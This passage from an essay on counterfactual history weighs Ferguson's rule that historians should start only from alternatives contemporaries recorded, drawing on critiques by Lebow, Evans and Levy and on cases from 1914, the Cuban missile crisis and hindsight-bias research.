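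Beyond that point, no documents support the scenario. In *The Pity of War* Ferguson wrote that the Continent could have become "something not wholly unlike the European Union we know today". According to Reilly's summary of the chapter in *The Long View*, Europe could have reached much the same position as in 2000 without the Great Depression, the Second World War or the hurried end of the British Empire. No one in 1914 was considering such a future. If Ferguson's rule covers only an author's starting point, he has kept to it, but the rule then places no limit on the part that made his scenario famous.

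Lebow calls the suggestion "outlandish" and lists what it assumes. Germany has to defeat Russia as well as France, organise the Continent so that other nations benefit, and win over their peoples. It must then be satisfied with what it has and fight no more wars in Europe, and its politics must become liberal and peaceful. With the defeat of France, that makes six steps. If each had an even chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence would be one in sixty-four. Even if each were 80 per cent likely, it would be only about one in four. Lebow objects that Ferguson never tries to connect the steps.

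Much depends on what sort of country imperial Germany was. Ferguson presents it as a power on the defensive, pushed towards war by its neighbours' preparations, and such a country might well have been content with a customs union. Lebow replies that most historians hold Austria-Hungary and Germany primarily responsible for the war. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *Catastrophe 1914* (2013), the journalist and historian Max Hastings called the Germany of 1914 a militarised autocracy whose victory would have been a disaster. Harcourt's journal is evidence of what British ministers were considering, so it can't settle this disagreement about Germany.

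A review in American Diplomacy, *The Pity of War* (2000), praises Ferguson for examining the realistic options open to decision-makers but criticises him for replacing old myths with new ones, citing his passage on the European Union. That seems fair, as Ferguson is stronger on Britain's choice than on its distant results.

Lebow also accuses Ferguson of breaking his own rule elsewhere in *The Pity of War*, where Ferguson argues that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the war. In 1913 General Erich Ludendorff had a plan to add 300,000 men to the army. Ferguson thinks that Germany could have afforded it and that its leaders would then have felt safer. Lebow objects that the chancellor never seriously considered the plan, which Ferguson himself calls "politically impossible". This breaks the rule only if the person who had to decide must have considered the alternative. Ludendorff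 considered his own plan, and the record survives. Lebow's better objection, which doesn't depend on the rule, is that France and Russia would probably have enlarged their armies in turn. If each had added only half as many men, the German generals would have been no better off.

Another of Ferguson's suggestions breaks the rule if the decision-maker himself must have considered the alternative. Ferguson proposes that in April 1918, when the German offensive had stalled, Ludendorff should have withdrawn, offered to give up Belgium and asked for an armistice. Lebow says this doesn't seem to have occurred to Ludendorff.

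### Wishful thinking

Evans argues more broadly that most counterfactual history is "mere wishful thinking". He says that most of the historians who write it are conservatives, and gives two reasons. Conservatives put more weight on the actions of a few individuals, whereas historians on the left look to larger social and economic forces. Also, as a long period of Conservative government in Britain was ending in the mid-1990s, right-wing historians began to consider how things might, or perhaps should, have turned out differently.

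Ferguson's chapter on 1914 is an obvious target for criticism. Griffiths, who interviewed him in 1997, described him as one of a group of youngish Eurosceptic historians who also wrote right-wing journalism. Ferguson expected people to find a political subtext in the chapter because they knew he was sceptical about the Maastricht treaty, which had created the European Union. He denied approaching it that way, but said he did think it would have been better for Britain not to intervene. He summed up the argument for her by saying that Germany dominated Europe anyway in 1997, so Britain might as well have stayed out and kept its strength and wealth. Ferguson wants historians to see the choice as people saw it at the time, but here he judged it by how things stood eighty years later, which nobody in Asquith's cabinet could have known.

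Ferguson replied to Evans in 2017, in the forum with Elman and colleagues. He says that the serious literature on counterfactuals began in the philosophy of history, and that political scientists and game theorists have since added to it. As far as he knows, none of them is a nostalgic conservative. He also quotes Evans's own books. In *The Coming of the Third Reich*, Evans says that things might have gone differently at almost every turn, and in *Altered Pasts* he suggests that civil war would probably have followed if the plotters of July 1944 had killed Hitler. Ferguson concludes that Evans is a "closet counterfactualist".

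Ferguson's reply is a good answer to the claim that counterfactuals belong to the right. Several chapters of *Virtual History* support it by describing worlds that few people would wish for, such as a Nazi empire in the east and a Soviet Union that survives. Diane Kunz, whom Griffiths calls a "dyed-in-the-wool" Democrat, argues in her chapter that the United States would have gained little if Kennedy had lived. But the reply doesn't mention the 1914 chapter, so Evans may still be right about that scenario even if he is wrong about the genre.

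Evans also complains that counterfactual historians treat decision-makers as "free-floating agents". Both men have a point about 1914. The ministers faced a real choice and argued about it for days. But they also knew that if they did not take the country to war, their rivals were ready to do so. A historian who looks only at the options in the ministers' diaries could therefore overestimate how much they controlled.

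The records of 1914 also let a wishful historian choose from more than one option. Some of Grey's critics say that he could have prevented the war by warning Germany early on that Britain would fight for France. Three influential officials, including Henry Wilson and Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office, were convinced that Britain had to stand by France and Russia, and Crowe despaired at Grey's caution. Someone who thinks Britain was too timid could therefore start from their advice, have Grey issue the warning and end the story with peace. Ferguson starts from the peace party and ends with a prosperous customs union. Both writers would have documents for their starting points and would get the results they preferred. German historians have been very sceptical that a warning would have worked, but they reached that view by studying German policy, since the fact that officials in London recommended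 a warning doesn't show whether it would have worked.

### The other chapters of *Virtual History*

Reilly's review allows a partial check of Ferguson's claim that every chapter starts from alternatives people at the time saw as realistic. Reilly discusses all nine chapters and usually identifies the turning point, but seldom the documents behind it. In the table, "yes" means that people at the time clearly considered the change, and the last column shows what remains unconfirmed.

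| Chapter | Change to the past | Did contemporaries consider it? | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Adamson, England without Cromwell | Charles I attacks the Scots in 1639 instead of withdrawing after talks | Probably: he had begun an invasion | Which records show him weighing an attack |
| J. C. D. Clark, British America | The Stuart dynasty lasts longer and shares power among several parliaments | Not shown | Whether anyone at the time proposed the scheme |
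| Alvin Jackson, British Ireland | Parliament enacts Irish Home Rule in 1912 | Yes: the government and its opponents privately explored a compromise | Whether they had done so by 1912 |
| Niall Ferguson, Britain in 1914 | Britain stays neutral or sends its army late | Yes | Nothing about the starting point |
| Andrew Roberts, Hitler's England | Germany invades in May 1940 | Partly: Germany planned an invasion for the autumn | Whether anyone had urged an invasion in May |
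| Michael Burleigh, Nazi Europe | Germany defeats the Soviet Union | Yes, as an outcome: Hitler planned for it | Which event in the war the chapter changes |
| Jonathan Haslam, Stalin's war or peace | The cold war never begins | Partly: Churchill and Stalin negotiated over spheres of influence | Whether the chapter starts from those talks |
| Diane Kunz, Camelot continued | Kennedy survives in 1963 | Not as a choice | Nothing about the starting point |
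| Mark Almond, 1989 without Gorbachev | Someone else leads the Soviet Union | Yes, as an outcome: Western experts expected the system to last | Whether the Soviet leadership seriously considered someone else |

Kunz's counterfactual, in which Kennedy survives, is the clearest breach, unless the rule also allows outcomes that people took for granted. Lebow says that the rule excludes all counterfactuals that start from accidents, such as John Hinckley killing Reagan, so it should also exclude Kennedy's escape. Oddly, he doesn't make this criticism of Kunz, and instead calls her chapter a "hatchet job" with no serious counterfactual analysis.

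Kunz's argument about Vietnam does use a recorded option, however. Reilly explains that before his death Kennedy was considering withdrawing some of the American advisers from Vietnam, because his own advisers had told him that the current level of aid would win the war by 1965. A few months later the same people were telling Lyndon Johnson that the situation was about to collapse. Kunz concludes that Kennedy would have escalated the war much as Johnson did. A historian who knew only that Kennedy had considered withdrawal could easily conclude that he would have withdrawn. Kunz reaches the opposite conclusion because she asks why he was considering it. She uses the records better than the rule requires, even though her chapter starts from an event that the rule seems to exclude.

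Adamson's chapter also depends on more evidence than the rule requires. Charles could certainly have fought the Scots in 1639. The scenario is interesting because they were much weaker than the English knew, so an attack might have removed the only organised threat to him in Britain. Charles's deliberations would show only what he believed about the Scots, so Adamson needs evidence of their real strength. This may be why Lebow praises him, along with Clark, for "sensibly" ignoring Ferguson's restrictions.

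In May 1940 Britain had almost no ground defences, but Germany did not have the ships ready for an invasion. Roberts therefore has to change more than a decision, because his scenario requires the Germans to have begun preparing for Britain when they began preparing for France. Their invasion plans show that they wanted to cross the Channel, but not that they could have done so in May.

Jackson keeps closest to the documents, and Reilly finds his chapter one of the more "painfully constrained". From the private discussions of the Liberal government and the Ulster Protestants, Jackson concludes that they could have agreed to leave four or six counties out of Home Rule for a fixed number of years. This deal would have been much like the settlement Ireland reached in the 1920s after a rebellion, and that settlement led to a civil war. He can suggest only that Ireland might have avoided the rebellion,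 though probably not the civil war.

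## Does the rule pick out the options that were really open?

British neutrality in 1914 suited Ferguson's rule unusually well because it left far more records than most alternatives have. The rule is a good guide only if the alternatives people recorded are mostly the ones that were open, meaning that they could realistically have come about as things then stood. An alternative to a decision was open if it belonged to the choice set, which includes every option the decision-maker had, whether or not he thought of it. An alternative to an accident was open if the event could easily have gone the other way.

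The rule can exclude an alternative that was open or admit one that was not. The table below illustrates both errors with made-up numbers. Suppose a historian has listed a hundred alternatives to some event and somehow knows that twenty were open.

| Imaginary numbers | Open | Not open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered, and the record survives | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Considered, but no record survives | 4 | 2 | 6 |
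| Never considered | 8 | 74 | 82 |
| All alternatives | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Ferguson's rule keeps only the twelve alternatives in the top row. Eight of them were open, or two in three, compared with one in five on the whole list. A rule with these results would not be arbitrary in the sense of being no better than chance, but it would drop twelve of the twenty open alternatives. A historian who wants a few dependable starting points could accept that, but one who wants to know what might have happened would miss most of it.

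The numbers are also based on the assumption that documents survive by chance. Two in three of the considered alternatives were therefore open whether or not a record survived, so requiring a surviving record excludes four open alternatives without making the rest any more likely to have been open.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real event, because nobody has a full list of the alternatives or knows for certain which were open. Expert judgement is an unreliable substitute. In one experiment that Lebow describes, he and Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when some kind of peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and when all the more violent endings became impossible. Logically these are the same question, yet the experts saw substantially more room for other outcomes when they answered the second. If specialists' sense of what was open shifts with the wording,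 Ferguson has a good reason to want evidence from the time, though that evidence also has gaps.

### Accidents

Lebow objects to the rule most fully in his 2000 review, where he writes that Ferguson's criteria "would exclude entire categories of plausible-world counterfactuals", meaning the ones that aim to be realistic. The excluded alternatives include those that depend on impulse, oversight, error, acts of nature, or separate chains of events that happened to meet. He says that under the rule we could not contemplate a world in which the Spanish commander in the Netherlands, the duke of Alba, stayed healthy in 1572, or Franz Ferdinand's car kept to its planned route, or Hitler died in a car accident, or Hinckley killed Reagan.

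Hitler's accident is the clearest case. According to Lebow, it nearly killed him in the summer of 1930. It is hard to imagine that any politician had considered that possibility, and his death would have been no more likely if one had. A near miss is about the best evidence a historian can have that an alternative was open, but the rule ignores it.

In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) thinks that, before the event, the plot to kill the archduke was "undoubtedly" more likely to fail than to succeed. If he is right, the rule excludes the archduke's survival even though a well-informed observer would have expected it that morning. Levy also points out that the plot could have failed in several ways. Princip might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired after the first attack, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each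 case.

But the archduke's car is a weaker example than Lebow supposes. Somebody planned the route, so people at the time had certainly considered the car following it. Lebow says that Princip was lamenting his failure when the car stopped in front of him, so for a while even the assassin thought the archduke would live. Alba's masters presumably expected him to go on commanding his army, and Hinckley must have considered killing Reagan, since he tried to. Only Hitler's car accident clearly fails the consideration test if any contemporary's thoughts count, but all four examples fail if the test covers only options that decision-makers deliberately weighed.

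Ferguson could therefore keep many counterfactuals about accidents by reading his rule broadly, but he would then have to accept whatever any assassin, planner or optimist had in mind. Many of their hopes were unrealistic, so the broad reading admits some alternatives that were really open along with others that were not.

Alba's illness also shows where Evans differs from Lebow. Lebow says that when the duke fell ill, his inexperienced son took over the siege of Haarlem, refused the town's offer to surrender on terms, and so prolonged the Dutch revolt. Philip II of Spain came to believe that the Dutch were holding out only because of English support, and decided to deal with England. The historian Geoffrey Parker suggests that the defeat of the Spanish Armada then opened North America to settlers from northern Europe.

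Evans distrusts long chains like this. In the passages from *Altered Pasts* that Ferguson quotes at length in the 2017 forum with Elman and colleagues, Evans discusses counterfactual history in general, not Ferguson's rule. He grants that assassinations, royal deaths and battles could easily have turned out differently, but argues that these changes would probably have had the effects people claim only if the wider context had also been different. He therefore disputes the consequent, and his view of the antecedent is much the same as Lebow's.

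Ferguson's reply to Evans seems to conflict with his own rule. He writes that the weather doomed the Armada and favoured D-Day, and that small decisions, "more random than determined", can have enormous consequences. He complains that Evans sees no need to consider alternative outcomes, however narrowly history missed them, and never discusses what would have happened if Georg Elser's bomb had killed Hitler in November 1939. Commanders do write down their worries about the weather, and Elser had certainly considered killing Hitler, so some of these alternatives might pass on a broad reading of the rule. But Levy cites Parker's argument that Spain could easily have won in 1588 without some unexpected shifts in the wind. If the shifts were unexpected, it is unlikely that anyone recorded their absence as an alternative.

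### Options and outcomes nobody saw coming

The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Levy quotes, agrees that historians should examine the options people considered. But he also wants them to examine the options that people failed to see or take seriously, and to ask what else those people could have done in the circumstances. Levy accepts this as long as the historian explains why the leaders neglected the option.

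Levy counts a counterfactual as a minimal rewrite if a small change would have led leaders to consider an option they neglected. For example, a message may have gone astray in an office that normally ran smoothly, or an erratic leader may have ignored the option for no clear reason. Levy does not count it as minimal if leaders neglected the option because they thought that the state lacked the resources, that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, or that they would suffer for it at home. Imagining that they chose it would then require a much larger change to the past, either to their beliefs or to the politics they had to work in.

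Levy's condition addresses the question of what was open more directly than Ferguson's rule does. If a telegram is lost, a government may never consider an option that it would certainly have discussed had the telegram arrived, and Ferguson's rule excludes the option for that reason alone. But Levy's condition requires the historian to find out why something did not happen, which can be difficult. An option may be missing from a cabinet's papers because nobody thought of it or because everybody thought it hopeless, and the papers may look the same in both cases.

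Historians can test the rule on events that actually happened, since those must have been possible. For each event, they can check whether anyone ten years earlier had recorded the prospect of it. Whenever no one had, the rule would have excluded an open alternative.

Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, names several events that would come close to failing this test. He says that hardly anybody predicted the beginning or end of the cold war, let alone the collapse of the Soviet Union. In the later decades of the cold war, members of the American national security community thought it possible, if not likely, that the Soviet Union would pull ahead militarily. Lebow also recalls that the social upheavals of the 1960s surprised his senior colleagues at Brooklyn College, where he took his first teaching post in 1965.

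His list is limited evidence, because he chose surprises and did not count the events that people foresaw. "Hardly anybody" is also not nobody, and on the broad reading, one person who foresaw an event is enough to satisfy the rule. But Ferguson himself allows for outcomes that no one expected, since he tells historians to give them less importance than the possibilities people contemplated. If people could fail to anticipate what happened, they could also fail to anticipate things that nearly happened, and a historian who follows the rule will never discuss those.

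### Options on paper that were closed

The rule can also admit options that were not really open, an error that gets less attention from Ferguson's critics. General Ludendorff's plan to enlarge the German army in 1913 is a documented example. It passes the broad reading of the rule, although Ferguson himself called it politically impossible. Money was probably not the obstacle. Lebow accepts that the government could have raised taxes, or that the Reichsbank, which was hoarding gold, could have bought a large issue of treasury bills.

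Levy's condition would exclude the plan, because leaders who neglect an option for fear of trouble at home were not close to choosing it. Ferguson's rule is more permissive in this case. Levy quotes another strict version from the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, who suggest that historians should confine themselves to policies that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated."

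Their wording excludes most of the options that were written down but not really open. British neutrality would probably pass, and Ludendorff's plan would not, since it never came close to approval. But by adding "available" and "narrowly defeated", they require the historian to judge what was feasible and how close the contest was, which Ferguson hoped to leave to the people of the time. Their wording still excludes the accidents and unseen options that Ferguson's rule excludes, and it excludes others too, such as an option that a cabinet considered but unanimously rejected because of a false report.

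People also put options on paper without meaning them, just as Khrushchev told officials what they wanted to hear. Someone might ask for a study of a policy to delay it, or a general might draft an extravagant plan to get half of it. Ferguson's requirement that historians accept the record as valid doesn't solve this problem, because a memorandum can be genuine even if its author never wanted the option it describes. To find out what the author wanted, a historian has to study his other papers, his rivals and what he did next.

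Evans's complaint about "free-floating agents" applies here too, although he doesn't direct it at the rule. A minister's note doesn't show that his party would have followed him or that the treasury could have found the money.

### Missing records and the séance

Lebow says the rule confines historians to elites who made written records and to deliberate decisions, where people are likely to weigh alternatives carefully. He says it also confines them to political systems where leaders feel secure enough to write down their thoughts or share them with colleagues, journalists, family or friends. Levy makes a similar point about repressive governments and groups who left no written records.

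Repression is a bigger problem for the rule than the imaginary table suggests, because the table assumes that records disappear by chance. Under a dictatorship, records of dangerous ideas are much more likely to be missing. An official could freely write down a plan for another canal but had every reason not to record a thought of replacing the leader. A historian who relied on the surviving papers would find many proposals for canals and few for a new leader, and might conclude that the regime was more secure than it was.

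Lebow's proposal for studying Gorbachev's importance shows how a historian can work without the minutes of a meeting at which anyone weighed the alternatives. He asks what would have happened if someone else had succeeded Konstantin Chernenko as Soviet leader in 1985, and suggests studying the careers and policies of other possible successors, such as Viktor Grishin, Grigory Romanov and Yegor Ligachev. The historian can then use their past commitments and the country's political situation to infer what each would probably have done. In a joint study with George Breslauer, Lebow concluded that different leaders or tactics could have sped up, slowed or derailed the end of the cold war.

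Lebow and Stein searched archives in four countries but found no hard evidence of motive for some key decisions in the Cuban missile crisis. They suspect that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his aims mattered most. Both he and Kennedy were unwilling to share their reasoning with even their closest advisers. Scholars have studied this crisis intensively, so the evidence for ordinary decisions will usually have larger gaps.

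But this evidence is about motives, and Ferguson's rule depends only on whether people considered an alternative. A historian can know that Kennedy's advisers wanted an air strike on the missiles without knowing exactly why Kennedy refused. The Cuban research is therefore better evidence that it is hard to estimate what a leader would have done than that it is hard to find out which options he had.

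The crisis also provides a stronger objection to the rule. According to Lebow, the Kennedy administration did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear-tipped Luna missiles and authority to use them against an invasion. If the Americans had invaded, the Soviet troops might have destroyed the fleet, and the United States might have responded with a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The Americans could not have considered this outcome properly. The Soviet commanders had evidently considered at least using the missiles, but the earliest source Lebow cites for this appeared in 1992. For thirty years, a Western historian applying the rule to the available records would have left out one of the most important ways the crisis could have ended.

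Levy objected in a 2015 footnote that the record test is "too restrictive", because people don't write everything down and some records are lost. Ferguson replied in the forum two years later that the matter didn't belong in a footnote, since he regards records as fundamental to counterfactual history. He admitted that historians lose the alternatives that nobody recorded and those whose records nobody preserved. But he asked what else historians could do: "To guess what other options they contemplated? To hold a séance?"

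Ferguson's answer works against someone who accepts the consideration test but wants to drop the record test. If an alternative must have passed through somebody's mind, the historian needs some trace of that person's thinking. Levy's disagreement with him is deeper. Ferguson cites Levy as writing that historians should keep to alternatives that contemporaries considered, but Levy was quoting Ferguson in that sentence, and went on to accept Schroeder's view that historians can also examine options that contemporaries missed. Colin Elman, who introduced the forum, points out that Ferguson passes over this larger difference. A historian who asks whether a town could have held out for another month does not need to know what the commander was thinking.

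Historians also have an accepted way to infer thoughts that nobody recorded. Lebow notes that they usually infer people's motives from their personalities, goals, past behaviour and constraints. In his example, the historian Donald Kagan argues that the Athenian leader Pericles allied with Corcyra because he expected this to deter Sparta from helping Corinth. If deterrence failed, Pericles planned to stay behind Athens's walls until the Spartans tired of the war. Lebow calls this purely speculative, yet it appears in a highly regarded work of ordinary history. If scholars may attribute unrecorded expectations to Pericles to explain what he did, it is hard to see why they may not attribute an unrecorded alternative to him with the same care.

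Ferguson answers with Collingwood, who held that a historian can know nothing about a past event that has left no trace in the present. This is true, but it applies to every kind of evidence. Collingwood, an archaeologist of Roman Britain, accepted that people express thoughts through the things they make as well as in language. On that view, a defensive ditch is a record that the villagers who dug it feared an attack, even if none of them could write. Ferguson approves of this wider notion of a record, which partly answers the complaint about people who left no documents but doesn't help with officials who kept their thoughts to themselves.

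Sympathetic readers disagree about how closely the book that introduced the rule followed it. Andrew Gelman's blog praises Ferguson and most of his contributors for keeping fairly rigorously to actions that the historical figures were considering, while Lebow thinks that two of the best chapters sensibly ignore the restriction. Gelman's blog and Lebow may be reading the rule differently, but a rule meant to settle which scenarios are legitimate should make it easier to tell who has followed it.

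### Can interviews fill the gap?

In an earlier essay, which Elman quotes in the forum, Levy wrote that paper records may provide particularly compelling evidence of choices not made, but that historians should not exclude interviews with first-hand observers. Elman suspects that Ferguson might agree, because the rule allows for "some other form of record". In the imaginary table, interviews could recover some of the four open alternatives that people considered without leaving a record, but none of the eight that nobody considered. Interviews would help most with recent history, and with regimes whose officials can talk freely only after the government falls.

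The difficulty is that people give interviews after they know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth studied how this affects memory in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a 1974 report published as an article the following year. They examined what they called the remembered probabilities of "once-future things". For this they used President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow, beginning before anyone knew the outcomes.

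According to the Center for the Study of Intelligence, the experimenters drew up fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, chosen to cover the range of possible developments and to produce a wide spread of estimates. They asked 119 people how probable each outcome was, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. After the trips, the experimenters asked people to recall their predictions and compared these recollections with the original answers, which they had kept on file.

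Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, reports that people's memories of their predictions shifted towards what actually happened. Participants who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely later recalled having thought it likely. For events that did not happen, people tended to remember giving a lower probability than they had. For example, someone who had put the chance of a summit failing at 40 per cent might, after it succeeded, remember saying 20.

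Hindsight bias matters for interviews about counterfactuals because a counterfactual is always about something that didn't happen. A retired minister who once thought peace and war equally likely may sincerely remember that war was always coming. Historians who relied on his testimony would judge the alternatives less open than he did at the time. So hindsight bias should usually lead interviewers to drop alternatives that people took seriously, and it is less likely to produce false ones.

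The experiment is limited as evidence on Levy's proposal. The subjects were onlookers, not decision-makers, and the experimenters gave them the list of outcomes. They misremembered how likely an outcome had seemed, which is different from forgetting that they had thought of it. A former official might correctly recall that the cabinet discussed a compromise but badly misremember how likely it had seemed. The consideration test requires only that somebody contemplated the alternative, so the study casts less doubt on interviews used to establish that than on interviews about the odds.

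Evidence from real decision-makers is less tidy but more relevant. Lebow and Richard Herrmann interviewed American, Soviet and European politicians, diplomats and officers who had played prominent parts in the end of the cold war. Almost all believed it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also insisted that the developments they had personally been involved in, such as arms control and German unification, could easily have gone differently without their skill and good relations with the other side. They seemed unaware of the contradiction and struggled to reconcile the two beliefs when the interviewers pressed them.

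These answers suggest that vanity can counteract hindsight bias. People may call an outcome inevitable in general and then describe narrow escapes in which they were the hero. Politicians also use counterfactuals to distance themselves from decisions that turned out badly. Levy quotes Hillary Clinton, who voted in 2002 to authorise force in Iraq, saying in 2006 that she would not have done so if she had known what she learned later. A historian could not safely infer from this that she nearly voted against it.

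Ferguson had a good reply to Levy but did not use it. Earlier in the same essay, he cites Fischhoff and Beyth's study against Evans, arguing that after an event contemporaries exaggerate how probable it had been. He adds that historians make this worse because they like to read accounts written after the event. Memoirs are open to the same objection as late interviews, so when a witness gave an account matters more than whether it is on paper. When Ferguson first states the rule, he asks for "contemporary evidence", and a letter written before the outcome fits that description much better than an autobiography written thirty years later.

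Levy is still right that historians should not discard interviews. Where officials were afraid to write things down, late testimony may be the only evidence. The historian can ask witnesses separately which options came up, who raised them and why they went no further, and compare the answers with what the government did. Since hindsight makes people play down options that were not taken, a former official's memory of a serious discussion of one deserves consideration, especially if the story does not flatter him.

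## Does the rule bring determinism back in?

Ferguson wanted counterfactuals to do more than show which alternatives people had weighed. At the end of his introduction, he calls virtual history "a necessary antidote to determinism". Richard Evans thinks it has the opposite effect. A Guardian reviewer, quoted on Hachette Australia's page for *Altered Pasts*, says that Evans finds in counterfactual history "an even greater determinism", in which a few great men act freely and set off forces that nobody can then alter.

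The charge of determinism can mean three things. Evans objects that a counterfactual story allows one free choice and then treats everything that follows as fixed. Someone might also say that Ferguson's rule lets only deliberate choices vary, and so treats storms, illnesses and everything else as fixed. Lebow's arguments could support that charge, although he calls the rule too restrictive, not determinist. Finally, the rule may confuse belief with chance by treating what people expected as a measure of what was probable. This last charge arises from Ferguson's own wording.

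### One choice and then a single track

Evans objects mainly to what happens after the change. In *If I Had Been*, a collection whose contributors take the place of statesmen, Benjamin Franklin calms the quarrel with Britain and prevents the American Revolution. In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, a review of *Altered Pasts*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports Evans's objection that such essays put "enormous imaginary power" into the hands of individual politicians. Franklin may choose, but the colonists who wanted independence and the ministers in London have to do what the plot requires. Evans also finds long-range speculation unconvincing because it skips too many steps after the first change.

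This charge is awkward for Ferguson, who wrote that there are "no rails leading predictably into the future" and based his view of history on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, each event follows from earlier ones by fixed laws, but an initial difference too small to measure can grow until it changes the whole outcome. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz called this the butterfly effect, since a butterfly's wingbeat could in principle decide whether a hurricane struck a week later. Ferguson thinks history behaves in much the same way, so historians can believe that events have causes without believing that anyone could have predicted them.

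Chaos theory doesn't refute determinism. If each state of the world fixes the next, only one outcome was possible given exactly what came before, however hard it was to predict. Ferguson grants that the universe is "notionally deterministic". Chaos theory gives him a reason to distrust historians who derive a war from a few large causes, because some small difference they overlooked may have mattered just as much. That is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who derives three centuries of events from one king's victory.

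Ferguson's afterword to *Virtual History*, which joins the book's what-ifs into one history from 1646 to 1996, does something very like that. According to Uchronia's entry on the book, it is the only part that tries to construct a timeline. A reviewer quoted by Ferguson's publisher says the scenario begins with Charles I's defeat of the Covenanters, the Scots who had resisted his changes to their church. The blurb on Ferguson's website describes the "likely historical ripples" of continued Stuart rule, from a King James III in 1701 to a Nazi-occupied England and an American prime minister called Kennedy. The story ends with the collapse of the West in 1989–90.

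The chapters don't follow naturally from one another, because each author changes one thing in an otherwise real past. Jackson's chapter depends on the Liberals and Ulster Protestants of 1912, and Ferguson's on Asquith's divided cabinet. If the Stuarts had kept both their throne and America, there is no reason to think any of these people would have held office, or even been born. According to Uchronia's *Afterword* entry, the timeline requires some historical "rebound" after each divergence. Events have to return close enough to their real course for the next chapter to begin.

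If history is chaotic, a small change should ripple outward and grow, but someone who believes in large impersonal forces would expect events to rebound to their original course. Lebow mentions a survey of international relations specialists in which those most attached to general theories were the most likely to imagine some further event that put history back on course.

A rebound can be reasonable if the author explains it. Lebow cites Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think a Spanish army that landed in 1588 would almost certainly have conquered England. They also think England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, because Philip II's successor was much less capable and had an overextended empire to hold together. An author who needs a rebound after every chapter needs a new reason each time. In his introduction, Ferguson quotes a thought experiment by the novelist Robert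 Musil, who imagined sending a generation of European infants back to Egypt in 5000 BC. History would repeat itself for a while and then, for reasons nobody could guess, begin to deviate, whereas in the afterword it deviates first and then returns.

Ferguson may not have meant the afterword very seriously, and a reviewer in The Spectator (1997) called it a "surreal narrative". But shorter and more sober scenarios have the same weakness, as simple arithmetic shows.

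Suppose the records prove that a king considered attacking his enemies, and a historian imagines that he did. The story then needs five later steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the ones before. The chance that the story is still on course is 70 per cent after one step, then 49, 34, 24 and finally 17:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

Ferguson's rule justifies considering the king's option, but it doesn't justify any of the five steps. Even if the historian chose the most likely development every time, his story could easily be wrong. If each step had just one alternative, with a 30 per cent chance, his would be the most probable of thirty-two possible stories, but it would still be wrong about five times in six. For him to have an even chance of being right, each step would have to be about 87 per cent likely.

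Lebow uses lower probabilities for a story in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and invents a new style that restrains romanticism. Nationalism is milder as a result, and Europe avoids both world wars and the Holocaust. He gives each of the five steps a 50 per cent chance, so the whole story has a chance of about 3 per cent.

These figures are the probability of one particular sequence of events. Other sequences may lead to the same outcome, so the outcome can be much more likely than any one of them. A historian who says "there would probably have been a war by 1920" is therefore more likely to be right than one who explains how it would have started.

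Ferguson can reply that the rule concerns starting points, and that an author could still describe several futures that might follow from them. The charge of allowing only one course of events therefore applies to the afterword and to the distant end of the 1914 scenario, but not to the rule itself, though the rule does nothing to prevent the fault.

Other historians prevent it by stopping early. Robert Gellately (2014), in *Altered Pasts*, a review with the same title as Evans's book, thinks it useful to ask what would have happened if Stalin had accepted Marshall aid, the American money for rebuilding Europe, because the question shows how badly the Soviet people needed the money. He thinks it would be a mistake to go on to imagine a post-war world without a cold war. James Banner, reviewing the same book in the Washington Examiner's *Past as Prologue* (2015), imagines the British winning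 at Saratoga and follows the consequences until there is a governor-general in the White House. He then imagines a hurricane in the path of the British fleet, and the sequence no longer holds.

### Letting only decisions vary

Ferguson's rule would exclude Banner's hurricane unless somebody had thought of it beforehand. Lebow lists accidents, mistakes, impulses and acts of nature among the things the rule excludes. If none of these may vary, every counterfactual must keep each storm on the day it arrived and have the archduke's car stop in front of Princip. The rule then lets a few ministers choose differently but holds everything around them fixed.

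Ferguson doesn't believe this. His introduction draws on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that the survivors of a great extinction were lucky, and that life would have evolved quite differently if the catastrophe had taken another form, though nobody was there to consider the alternatives. Ferguson's rule contradicts this argument if it defines which alternatives were really plausible, as its wording suggests, but not if it only limits which alternatives historians should write about. A historian can ask what Asquith's cabinet might have done, and leave out the wind, without claiming that the wind was bound to blow as it did.

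Ferguson also replies that determinists believe only one future was possible, so a historian who recovers several that people took seriously is already resisting determinism. This is a good answer to anyone who says that the rule promotes determinism, since the rule requires historians to give weight to outcomes that never happened. But it doesn't prove that the past was open. The cabinet's days of argument show that the future looked open to the ministers, but Carr could have agreed that they argued for days and still have held that the result was never in doubt.

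Historians who keep to the records do not always conclude that events could have gone differently. Ferguson praises the political scientist Frank Harvey for "playing by the historian's rule" in *Explaining the Iraq War*. Harvey used archives to show that Al Gore, as president, would have received much the same intelligence and advice as George W. Bush, and concluded that Gore would also have gone to war. Benjamin Mueller, a scholar of international relations whose essay appeared in the forum alongside the one by Elman and colleagues, points out that counterfactuals can support determinist arguments as easily as arguments for contingency. If the war would have happened under either president, the choice of president seems hardly to have mattered.

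Mueller thinks Harvey is much too confident. He cites Barack Obama, who in August 2013 defied the expectations of Washington's foreign policy establishment and did not bomb Syria. Obama's restraint shows that a president can refuse what his advisers expect of him, so Harvey's evidence about the advice Gore would have heard leaves open what Gore would have done in 2003.

Ferguson's replies don't remove a milder complaint. In the symposium that the forum discusses, the historian Francis Gavin warned that counterfactuals can tempt scholars to concentrate on individuals, and on accidents that are easy to imagine going differently, at the expense of deeper conditions that are harder to change. Ferguson's rule reduces the temptation to rely on accidents but increases the temptation to concentrate on individuals, at least when historians apply it only to decision-makers. That bias gives a misleading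 picture of who could change things, but it isn't determinism.

### Is Evans the determinist?

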